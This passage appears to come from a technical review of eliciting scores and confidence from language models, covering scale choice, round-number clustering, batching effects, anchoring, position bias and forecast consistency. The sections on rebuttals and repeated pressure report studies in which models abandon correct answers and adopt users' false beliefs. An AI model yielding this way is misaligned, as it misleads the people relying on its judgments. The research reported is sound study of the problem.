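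The choice of judge affected agreement with the students more than the choice of scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for the small Mistral model.

The model judges did worst on summaries, and no scale fixed this. Their panel's reliability was 0.573 on the 0–5 scale, 0.628 on 0–10 and 0.601 on 0–100, while the students' was 0.930 on 0–5. These figures seem to be reliabilities of each panel's average rating, which favours the larger student panel, but six students would still have reached about 0.87.

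Changing the rating scale may change more than the units. After rescaling, a judge's 0–5 scores nearly matched its 0–100 scores for toxicity, with an average ICC of 0.946 across the judges, but the average was only 0.752 for open-ended answers. Some of that disagreement is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the judges ran at temperature 1. Li and colleagues give no figure for repeated runs on a single scale, so the size of that variation is unknown. The prompts may also have contributed. The printed prompt for summaries specifies scores from 0 to 5 near the top and leaves a slot for the range at the end. If the researchers changed only the slot, the judges received contradictory instructions on the longer scales.

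### Round numbers

A model asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 uses very few of the possible values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to state its confidence as an integer, where the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty.

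On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and got 79% of those right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, which it did on 42% of the questions, and it got 85% of those right.

 In other words, 15% of the answers it rated at 95 were wrong, three times as many as that figure implies.

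Clustering causes trouble for software that acts on a threshold. Llama 4 Maverick answered exactly 90 on 36% of the questions, so changing a rule from accepting answers "at 90 or above" to accepting only those "above 90" would change the outcome for all of those questions.

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers occur in training text. In the two open models they examined, multiples of five had over 92% of the token probability before sampling. The preference therefore comes from the model and not from sampling, but this result doesn't explain how the model acquired it. People round when they are unsure, and a model might also have learned that habit from the text.

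### Does 0–20 bring out better self-knowledge?

Dai and Wang then compared five integer scales by how well the replies separated right answers from wrong ones. They rescaled each reply to run from 0 to 1 and counted it as high confidence if it exceeded a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95. If H is the share of right answers with high confidence and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

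meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a model has high confidence in 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then meta-d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or 1.53. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, it would be 0.

The metacognitive efficiency ratio divides this by d′, a measure of how much information about correctness was available in the first place:

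M = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means the stated confidence captures all of that information. If d′ were 2 in the example, M would be 0.77. The averages below cover the six models and Llama 3 8B, an older, smaller model.

| Integer scale | Possible replies | meta-d′ | M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) |
| 0–10 | 11 | 1.45 | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) |
| 0–20 | 21 | 1.59 | 0.82 (0.78–0.86) |
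| 0–50 | 51 | 1.49 | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) |
| 0–100 | 101 | 1.51 | 0.76 (0.72–0.80) |

The models answered the same questions on both scales, so 0–20 and 0–100 should be compared using the interval for their difference, even though their separate intervals overlap. For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ was 0.08 higher on 0–20 (interval 0.03 to 0.14), and for Qwen3-30B it was 0.12 higher (0.05 to 0.19). All seven models did better on 0–20, and the advantage stayed the same when Dai and Wang raised the temperature for two of them. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of questions.

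It is less clear that the models assessed themselves better, because the 0.9 threshold falls in a different place on each scale. On 0–5 and 0–10, only the top value exceeds it. On 0–20, both 19 and 20 do, and on 0–100 everything from 91 up does, which just excludes the Llama 4 models' most frequent reply of 90. A scale can therefore get a better result simply because of where its steps fall. The ratio is also weak because researchers normally compute d′ from a task with two kinds of stimulus, such as a tone that is present or absent, and most of these questions have no such pair. Dai and Wang's formula for d′ reuses the confidence scores with a different cut-off, so M is better read as an index for comparing scales than as the share of its self-knowledge that a model expresses.

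The calibration results have a similar problem, because most of GPT-5.2's apparent gain on the general knowledge questions came from where the bin edges lay. When the scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20, its calibration error fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of replies.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested the 0–20 scale in *I-CALM*, using GPT-4o mini on factual questions from PopQA. The Brier score was 0.35 on 0–20 and 0.36 on 0–100, and the calibration error was 0.41 on both. A scale from 0 to 1 with four decimal places did slightly better, at 0.34 and 0.38. The model got about 62% of the questions wrong, so stating 38% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.24. None of the scales came close to correcting the model's overconfidence.

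This result does not refute Dai and Wang, because Zong and colleagues tested one older model and did not compute the efficiency ratio. Confidence on 0–20 also correlated slightly more strongly with the model's token probabilities (0.59, against 0.55 on 0–100), so it may have carried a little more information. But switching to 0–20 should make probabilities only slightly more accurate at best.

### Why 0–5 did well with judges and badly with confidence

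The two results for 0–5 conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues allowed fractions, so even a judge limited to one decimal place would have had 51 possible scores. Dai and Wang required integers, which left six possible replies. The judges' experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers, while the confidence experiment changed both the range and the number of possible replies.

The two experiments also measured different things. One measured agreement with people, which depends on how people use the scale. A scale can improve agreement by leading students and models to place their scores in similar positions. The other measured self-assessment, which depends on whether the model can tell which of its answers are more likely to be correct. Most confidence replies lie near the top of the scale, so a model limited to integers from 0 to 5 has to choose between 4 (80%) and 5 (100%)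 and can't give the 90 or 95 it would otherwise give.

For most forecasts, coarse steps reduce accuracy only slightly. Rounding a well-calibrated probability by an amount e adds e² to its expected Brier score. An integer 0–20 scale requires rounding by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most about 0.0006. A 0–5 scale adds at most 0.01.

Rare events are the exception because they need a finer scale. If the yearly chance of a serious attack is 0.5%, the closest answers on a 0–20 scale are 0 and 5%. An analyst who multiplies the answer by a loss of $100 million would get an expected loss of zero or $5 million instead of $500,000, yet the Brier score would barely change. For such questions it is safer to ask for a percentage with decimals or a frequency such as "1 in 200".

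### Ranges with unusual end points

Raising the bottom of the scale did not stop models from crowding at the top when Dai and Wang tried 20–100, 40–100 and 60–100, even though they told the models each time that the lowest number meant no confidence at all. The average efficiency ratio of the six main models was 0.77 on 0–100, 0.76 on 20–100, 0.68 on 40–100 and 0.58 on 60–100. On 60–100, the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered only 3% of the scale.

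Part of this drop is arithmetic. Suppose a model keeps answering 95 whichever scale it is given. On 0–100 that rescales to 0.95, but on 60–100 it becomes (95 − 60)/40, or 0.875, which is below the threshold for high confidence. The order of the replies can stay the same, but software that rescales them would still get the wrong number.

Unfamiliar ranges caused more obvious failures. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies were clearly outside the range. Between 58% and 68% were multiples of five, although only seven of the 36 permitted values are. Even changing 0–100 to 0–97 lowered the ratio by 0.02 for every model. Unfamiliar ranges seem to have no benefit that offsets these problems, so a scale should start at zero and end at a familiar round number.

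### "Probability", "confidence" and "certainty"

"Confidence" and "probability" are not interchangeable. A blind guess on a four-option question has a 25% probability of being right, but a model could reasonably report "no confidence at all" in it, which is 0 on Dai and Wang's scale. Treating that 0 as a probability makes the model look badly calibrated even though it followed the instructions.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) used seven prompts to ask models how likely their answers were to be correct. Three asked for a "probability" on different ranges, one for "confidence", one for "certainty", and two for a phrase from a list running from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". Scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the seven prompts. When Xia and colleagues reworded only the request for the answer,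 the figure was 1.4 points. The request for confidence therefore deserves more care than the request for the answer. However, no experiment covered here isolates the effect of choosing "probability", "confidence" or "certainty". In this one, the "certainty" prompt as printed also changes the range from 0–1 to 0–10. The comparison also doesn't show which wording gives the most accurate numbers.

Answers given as verbal phrases agreed least with those from the other prompts, particularly for models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The phrases also have to be converted to numbers. Xia and colleagues' table converts both "Likely" and "Probably" to 0.70 and "Almost Certain" to 0.95, so a model cannot report 99%. The values come from research on how people interpret such phrases, and a model may use the phrases differently.

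The best wording for a forecast is "the probability that" followed by the event, because it has a fixed meaning and can be checked against the outcome. For confidence in an answer, "the probability that your answer is correct" has the same advantage. The end points of the scale need equally clear labels. When Dai and Wang reversed them for GPT-5.2, so that the lowest number meant certainty, the efficiency ratio fell by 0.03, as much as it had risen for this model with the move to a 0–20 scale.

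### Leniency

Managers who rate their staff tend to avoid the bottom of the scale. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found that GPT-5-mini did the same when asked to rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives. One version of the prompt used labels from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding". The other defined each rating as a fifth of the group, from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best.

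| Rating | Labels | Fifths of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 13.5% |

Nobody can show that the model's labels were wrong, since most of these executives may have met expectations. But its ratings by fifths must be wrong as a set, because each fifth should contain 20% of the executives.

The model's ratings tend toward the middle of the scale, which can be sensible because a rater who knows nothing about an executive minimizes average error by answering 3 every time. The ratings are also lenient, which a lack of information does not explain. If each rating stands for a fifth of executives, the ratings should average 3.0, but the model's averaged 3.57. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores out more but raised the average further, and still only 0.8% of executives received a 1.

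Leniency largely disappeared once the model had data and could compare each worker with the rest. In another of Rilke and Sliwka's studies, GPT-5-mini rated online workers who had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images. It was given each worker's results for ten of the images and the mean and standard deviation for all workers. When asked to rate workers by fifths, it put between 16% and 22% of them in each group. With the verbal labels, 57% still got the middle rating, because nothing in the prompt indicated how many correct images would exceed expectations.

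The researchers also asked for a rating from 0 to 100 that should match the worker's overall percentage. The model's ratings followed the line 20.2 + 0.525 × the percentage correct in the sample. A worker with three of ten correct therefore got about 36, between the observed 30 and the general average of 42.5. This is close to the best possible estimate from so small a sample. Human raters with the same information gave about 10 points more when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus. Telling the model about the bonus did not change its ratings.

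The typing study differs from the study of executives in several ways, so it does not show which piece of information removed the leniency. It still suggests describing each point on the scale by something the judge can observe, and including the typical range of results if it is available. Defining ratings as fifths of a group makes sense only when the model has information about the group. If every answer in a batch is good, giving a fifth of them the lowest rating creates a different error.

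### Direct scores, pairs and ranked lists

Instead of scoring items one at a time, a model can compare them, either by picking the better of two (pairwise comparison) or by sorting several at once (listwise ranking). Many researchers have assumed that models are better at comparing than at scoring, largely because of experiments on search results in which the scoring prompt offered only "relevant" or "not relevant".

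Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, tested whether the short scale was to blame. Four models from 2024 judged how relevant documents were to search queries, on scales with between 2 and 11 points. The researchers then sorted the documents by score and compared the result with a listwise ranking by the same model. Their measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results. These are GPT-4o's scores, averaged over ten public datasets:

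| Method | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 2-point score | 0.527 |
| 3-point score | 0.558 |
| 5-point score | 0.568 |
| 7-point score | 0.574 |
| 11-point score | 0.571 |
| Listwise ranking | 0.585 |

Most of ranking's advantage over scoring disappears once the scale has five points, and adding points beyond seven brings no further gain on average. Short scales do badly here partly because they give many documents the same score, which leaves the order of those documents undecided. Across the four models and ten datasets, a listwise method was significantly better than 11-point scoring in 9 of 40 cases, all on the same three datasets. However, on two private collections of tax and accounting documents, ranking did better than scoring for every model, though for most the margin was small. The relevance labels for these collections were created after the models were trained.

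Comparing documents did not reliably improve the scores themselves. When Godfrey and colleagues had the models score each document while ranking the list, the scores separated relevant from irrelevant documents significantly better in 10 of the 40 cases. In 17 cases, they did this significantly worse under both ranking methods tested. The listwise methods also used about 3.4 times as many tokens.

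The number of model calls grows faster with pairwise comparison, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 comparisons if the model is given each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for a position. The choices can also contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Li and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that leading judge models had inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases.

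Software can still turn pairwise choices into scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, each item has a strength s, and A beats B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). If A wins three times out of four, its strength is three times B's. These strengths are only relative, so the best of five bad answers still ranks first, and no pairwise result shows whether it deserves a pass. Comparison therefore suits tasks such as choosing the best of several drafts. Tasks that require a pass mark or a probability need direct scores, unless people have separately scored some of the items to fix the scale.

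### Choosing a scale on a pilot set

The differences between sensible scales are small and vary with the task, so two or three scales are worth testing on items that already have outcomes or expert scores.

1. Decide how the number will be used, and pick the measure to match. Use the Brier score for probabilities, a rank measure for sorting, the error rate at the pass mark for decisions, and the ICC or average error if the score itself matters.
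2. Take the pilot items from the real task, including enough bad answers or unlikely events to show whether the model ever uses the bottom of the scale. Keep the experts' scores on one scale throughout, so that a change in how people rate can't look like a change in the model.
3. Include the scale the experts used and at most two alternatives. For ratings, 0–5 with one decimal place is a reasonable candidate. For confidence, try 0–100 and 0–20. Write out what the end points mean and whether the model may use fractions.
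4. Run every item at least twice on each scale, in separate conversations. If two runs on one scale differ as much as runs on different scales, the scale isn't the main problem.
5. Plot the replies before calculating anything. Count the distinct values, the share taken by the three most common, and any replies outside the range. A threshold should not sit on one of the model's favourite numbers.
6. Compare the scales item by item. For measures that average over items, such as the Brier score, subtract one scale's score from the other's on each item. Draw a new sample of the same size from these differences, with replacement, and record its mean. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means gives a confidence interval. Godfrey and colleagues used this method, called the bootstrap, to compare ranking with scoring. For an ICC, resample the items and recalculate both scales'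 figures each time.
7. If the interval includes zero, keep the scale that is easiest to explain and use. If one scale does look better, check it on new items, because the best of several candidates usually owes some of its lead to luck.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the pilot needs about (2.8 × s/δ)² items, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Between Schoenegger and colleagues' two nearly equivalent forecasting prompts, s was 0.10 in Brier score. At that s, detecting an improvement of 0.02 takes about 200 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes nearly 800.

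## Single items, batches and follow-up turns

A program that scores hundreds of items can send each one to the model in a fresh context, put many into one prompt, or send them one after another in a single conversation. Even when the question and scale are the same, the model reads different text before it writes each number.

### What the model reads and what it costs

In a fresh context, the model reads the instructions and one item. In a batch, it reads the instructions and, say, 25 items, then writes its verdicts in order. When it writes the twelfth, its context contains all 25 items and its first eleven verdicts. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at each turn of a conversation the software resends the earlier items, the model's replies and anything the user said in between.

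The usual reason for putting several items in one context is cost. The provider charges full price for the instructions every time they are sent, unless they are cached. With caching, the provider stores its processing of a repeated opening passage and charges perhaps a tenth of the price to reuse it. The table shows the input cost per item, in full-price tokens, for instructions of 2,000 tokens and items of 100 tokens. It leaves out the model's replies and the one-time cost of filling the cache.

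| Arrangement | Without cache | With cache |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each item | 2,100 | 300 |
| Batches of 25 | 180 | 108 |
| One conversation of 25 turns | 3,300 | 420 |

The first two rows use a formula from *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), and the third applies the same accounting to a conversation. Batching saves 1,920 tokens per item without a cache but only 192 with one. The conversation costs the most, so it makes sense only if later questions need the earlier material. Caching works only if the shared text comes before the item, and commercial providers require that text to be at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model.

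### The same items in different batches

Batching assumes that the verdict on an item doesn't depend on the other items in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar tested this with five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models rated the harm in social media comments, graded short student answers and guessed the star ratings of reviews. A cutoff on each scale turned the ratings into yes/no decisions, such as whether an answer was fully correct.

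For each task, every model judged 2,000 items one at a time, then judged them in batches of 25 under three random groupings. The software always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the decisions. For comparison, Xie and Alanwar kept the batches the same and made a trivial change, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed.

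| Model | Harm: new batches | Harm: trivial change | Grading: new batches | Grading: trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Granite | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 |
| GLM-4 | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 |

Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on the same two tasks. Star ratings changed much less often, in 2.9% to 3.9% of cases, probably because most reviews leave little doubt about the rating.

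A decision could change between prompts even when its token probability was high. Qwen3-4B graded one student answer "correct" with a probability of 0.97 when it read the answer alone. It graded the same answer "partial" in one batch and "correct" in another, both times with a probability that rounded to 1.00. Smaller batches were only slightly better. With five items in a prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions still differed from those the models made on single items.

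A check against human labels would have missed most of this. Xie and Alanwar measured ranking accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. Two sets of decisions can be equally accurate and still disagree, because their errors can fall on different items. If each set is wrong about 30% of the items, they can differ on anywhere from none of the items, if they share all their errors, to 60%, if they share none.

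An overall score can improve while most of the changed decisions get worse. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested models on deciding which studies to include in a literature review. In one review, batching raised a Llama model's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, although it made 85 decisions worse and only 29 better. F2 gives more weight to finding relevant studies than to avoiding irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini was steadier, but batching still changed between 1.3% and 14.0% of its decisions, depending on the review.

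Batches can also shift the whole set of scores. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it read them singly and 31% in batches. (GPT-5-mini's ratings of chief executives also became more lenient when it rated five at once.)

### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes which other items are in the prompt with an item (membership), their order, and the item's own position (slot). To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar also shuffled the existing batches, which changes order and slot but not membership. Any extra variation from new batches must come from membership. For example, if shuffling produced a variance of 0.125 and new batches produced 0.150, membership would account for 0.025, or a sixth of the total.

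In the main experiment, the order of the other items in the batch accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation, and the item's own position (its slot) accounted for 9% to 32%. In a follow-up with more shuffles, membership (which other items were in the batch) accounted for 11% to 22%. The remainder comes from slot and membership acting together. When the other items changed places, 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed, compared with about 10% to 12% in the later slots tested, where the model had already written other verdicts.

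Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict and edited its context. Replacing the earlier verdicts with another batch's changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring items' texts with another batch's changed 9% to 26%.

### Small shifts near a cutoff

Suppose a website removes every comment with a harm score above 0.5, and the scores of 1,000 comments are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each score shifts up or down by 0.03 at random, depending on the batch the comment is in. A comment at 0.90 stays above the cutoff, but a comment at 0.51 gets 0.54 in one batch and 0.48 in another. About 60 comments lie within 0.03 of the cutoff. If every comment is scored in two random batches, about half of those 60 shift in opposite directions, so about 30 decisions, or 3% of the total, change. The shifts make up only about 1% of the variance in the scores, so the ranking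 hardly changes.

The number of changed decisions grows with the square root of the variance from the shifts. Shifts three times as large would change three times as many decisions, but their variance would be nine times as large. Xie and Alanwar derive the same rule for bell-shaped scores. With the cutoff at the median, a context that contributes 1% of the variance changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% changes 14.4%.

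Because of the same square root, averaging scores over nine independent contexts cuts the variance to a ninth but the changed decisions only to about a third. A majority vote does worse because it ignores how far each score is from the cutoff, and shuffling a batch can't remove the effect of which items are in it. In the experiment, voting over nine orders of each batch left 52% to 60% of the changes and took nine times as many model calls. Fine-tuning may also help. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) trained a scorer to give consistent scores when the candidates are reordered, which made its decisions more stable at similar ranking quality, though they still depended on the order.

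Even the majority verdict from fifteen different batches disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority matched the human label in more than half of these disagreements, so the single-item verdict can't be assumed correct. The better argument for separate contexts is that a student's grade shouldn't depend on which other students' answers are in the prompt. Caching the instructions keeps the added cost low.

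### Earlier verdicts and scores

Earlier verdicts in a conversation also affect later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes/no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, either in a fresh context or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. The model's most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons, and 5 earlier turns had about as much effect as 50.

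The direction of the effect is less clear. Temkit concludes that a history pushes models towards "no" by about five percentage points on average. But by the paper's own formula, the probability of "no" fell by 11 points after mostly negative histories and by 10 points after balanced ones, while the probability of "yes" rose by 5 points after mostly positive ones. Every kind of history would then have made "yes" more likely. In a separate test of token probabilities in two of the models, "yes" was also more likely after both kinds of one-sided history. Temkit suggests that people who have to batch alternate items that deserve a yes with items that deserve a no. Whichever direction is correct, this seems unlikely to solve the problem, because the balanced histories had almost as much effect as the negative ones.

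The direction may vary because an earlier case contains both a verdict and a set of facts. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the two separately and found that they pushed the new decision in opposite directions. An earlier approval can encourage another approval, but strong facts in that case can make the next one look weak by comparison.

Previous scores included as metadata can also affect new ones. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, drawn at random from below 4. With this metadata, seven of the eight models gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points.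 GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

The size of the old score mattered little in the models examined more closely, so the effect may come more from telling the model that an earlier attempt failed than from the number itself. A real failed attempt would be some evidence about a revision, but here the score was random. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor telling the model to ignore the metadata reduced the shift. The old score should therefore be left out of the prompt unless it is meant to influence the new one, as in multi-round panels of simulated experts.

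### Whether models gain from seeing their own replies

Showing a model its first answer makes it more likely to keep that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then asked again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when the researchers replaced it with "xx". Asking "how sure are you?" in the same conversation is therefore not an independent second measurement.

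For ordinary chat, the full history often adds little. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, gave four models shortened versions of real conversations. A GPT-5 judge often rated the next reply as good as one written with the full history when one-sentence summaries replaced the model's earlier replies, or when only the latest exchange remained. Removing all the model's earlier replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it a lot.

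In 14.3% of 729 turns, GPT-5.2 also made an error based on its earlier replies, such as repeating a false fact, reusing unsuitable code or following an old assumption against the user's new instruction. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the three most common kinds of error disappeared from all 96 turns where they had been flagged. Some would probably have disappeared on any second run, but it is unlikely that all of them would have. Models were also less accurate on maths problems when users revealed them piece by piece than when they saw the whole problem at once, and removing the earlier replies recovered part of that loss. None of these tasks was forecasting, but the results support updating a forecast in a fresh prompt that contains the question and the new evidence, without the old forecast and its reasoning.

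### Rebuttals

People who doubt a model's number often argue with the model. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much the form of the argument matters. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and gave one model the other's answer and reasoning. In one version, they presented these as a user's rebuttal in a second turn. In another, they put both answers side by side in a single prompt and asked which was more accurate. Other versions included a rival answer without its reasoning. The table gives averages over eight models.

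| How the rival answer arrives | Model adopts it | If its first answer was right | If its first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User's rebuttal, with reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal request to assess the bare answer | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is X." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be X." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

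Seven of the eight models adopted the same argument more often when it came as a rebuttal than in a side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 37.6% for the rebuttal and 46.1% for the comparison. Even in the comparison, where no user was objecting, the models gave up nearly a third of their correct answers, so the conversation explains only part of the problem. The blunt assertion had by far the largest effect, although it contained no reasoning.

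The rebuttals improved accuracy overall, but mainly because of how Kim and Khashabi chose them. About half of the first answers were wrong, and in those cases the rival answer was always right. A perfect judge would have switched about half the time and gained 50 points of accuracy. When the models saw both answers side by side, they gained about 12 points. With the blunt assertion they gained about 9, and a user who was usually wrong would have made them less accurate. To test an objection, it is better to put both arguments into a new prompt without saying whose they are.

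### Repeated pressure

How often newer models give in under pressure depends heavily on whether they can check the claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions, with reasoning switched off, and then pushed a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion three times. By the end, the models had adopted that position in 1.3% of conversations about well-known facts, 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles and 77.0% of those about personal choices. Of these concessions, 84% first appeared right after the first push.

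On the hard puzzles, the models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they could not. Two models were retested at maximum reasoning, and they solved nearly all of these puzzles and never gave in. Most of the yielding on puzzles therefore came from models that could not reliably solve them. This matters for forecasts because nobody can look up the outcome yet. The questions closest to an unobserved quantity were about values that nobody has measured or that don't exist. Models asserted the user's figure in 8.0% of those conversations, ranging from none for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 to 35.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

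Longer arguments produced much higher rates in *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). There, another model played a stubborn user who held a false belief and adapted each objection to the last reply. Four commercial models accepted the belief in 25% to 51% of conversations within five turns and in 65% to 97% within 25. (These figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model failed to correct the belief at the start.)

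The 25-turn figures may be too high. Each conversation ended as soon as a model judge decided that the tested model had given in, so the judge had up to 25 chances to end it by mistake. If the tested model never gave in but the judge wrongly decided that it had on 2% of turns, about 40% of conversations would still be counted as giving in. A human annotator disagreed with the judge on 14% of a sample of these turns. The five-turn figures are less affected by this problem but are still far above the 1.3% for well-known facts, perhaps because the false beliefs were more obscure and the objections less repetitive.

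Some change of mind is reasonable. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer but be less sure. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice more weight than this rule allows. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models yield more when a claim has more apparent support or a more reliable source, which suggests that part of the yielding is ordinary use of evidence. To isolate the user's influence, *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's probability after "I think this will happen" with its probability after somebody else makes the same prediction. That comparison suits forecasting well, because it needs no outcome.

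### Which answer comes first

Showing a model two answers side by side removes the user's pressure but introduces position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the order. One judge in *OSCAR* (2026) chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when it judged the same pairs in both orders. The bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

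A judge's position bias on one task doesn't reliably predict its bias on another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared news summaries, GPT-4o mini chose whichever response came second in 273 of the 329 pairs where its verdict depended on the order. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judges had less position bias but still had some. Of eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), only GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference for a position in either of the two conditions tested.

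The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict only if the same answer wins both times and recording a tie otherwise. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties, which is right because its verdicts contain no information about the answers. The alternative is to average the two preference scores.

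Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders removes the advantage of position, but the measured preference is still weaker than it would be without the bias. Suppose a judge without position bias would choose A over B 60% of the time. If position bias multiplies the odds of choosing the first answer by nine, the judge chooses A 93% of the time when A comes first and 14% when it comes second, which averages to 54%. A is still preferred, but it takes more comparisons to detect the smaller margin. If many verdicts change with the order, switching to a different judge may cost less than running more comparisons in both orders.

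### Questions that belong together

Asking for each number in a separate context is a poor choice when the numbers have to be consistent with each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which a model, asked separately about two events, gives the first a probability of 0.40 and the second 0.50, even though the second cannot happen without the first. Anyone who treated these as fair prices would be willing to buy a $1 bet on the second event for 50 cents and sell a $1 bet on the first for 40 cents. They would lose at least 10 cents whatever happened, because they would owe $1 on the first bet whenever they collected $1 on the second.

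Bettors call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found strong evidence of this inconsistency when models forecast related events one at a time. Asking for all the forecasts in one prompt reduced the inconsistency almost to what rounding alone would cause, while averaging repeated separate answers reduced it only modestly.

Arithmetic can also repair the numbers afterwards. Replacing 0.40 and 0.50 with 0.45 for both lowers the total Brier score in every possible case: from 0.61 to 0.605 if both events happen, from 0.61 to 0.505 if only the first does, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if neither does. But the first forecast's own score gets worse if neither event happens, rising from 0.16 to 0.20. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* therefore proposes comparing the evidence and reasoning behind the two forecasts, since one may rest on a fact left out of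 the other.

Related quantities, such as the chance of an attack within one month, six months and a year, should share a prompt that includes no unrelated forecasts.

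## Panels of simulated experts

When nobody can measure a quantity, risk analysts usually ask several experts and combine their answers. Some now follow the same procedure but have one language model answer as every expert. This costs very little, and the estimates agree closely, mostly because they all come from the same model.

### Delphi and IDEA

A group that meets in a room tends to follow its most senior or most talkative member. The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping the experts apart. Each expert reads the same briefing and writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle.

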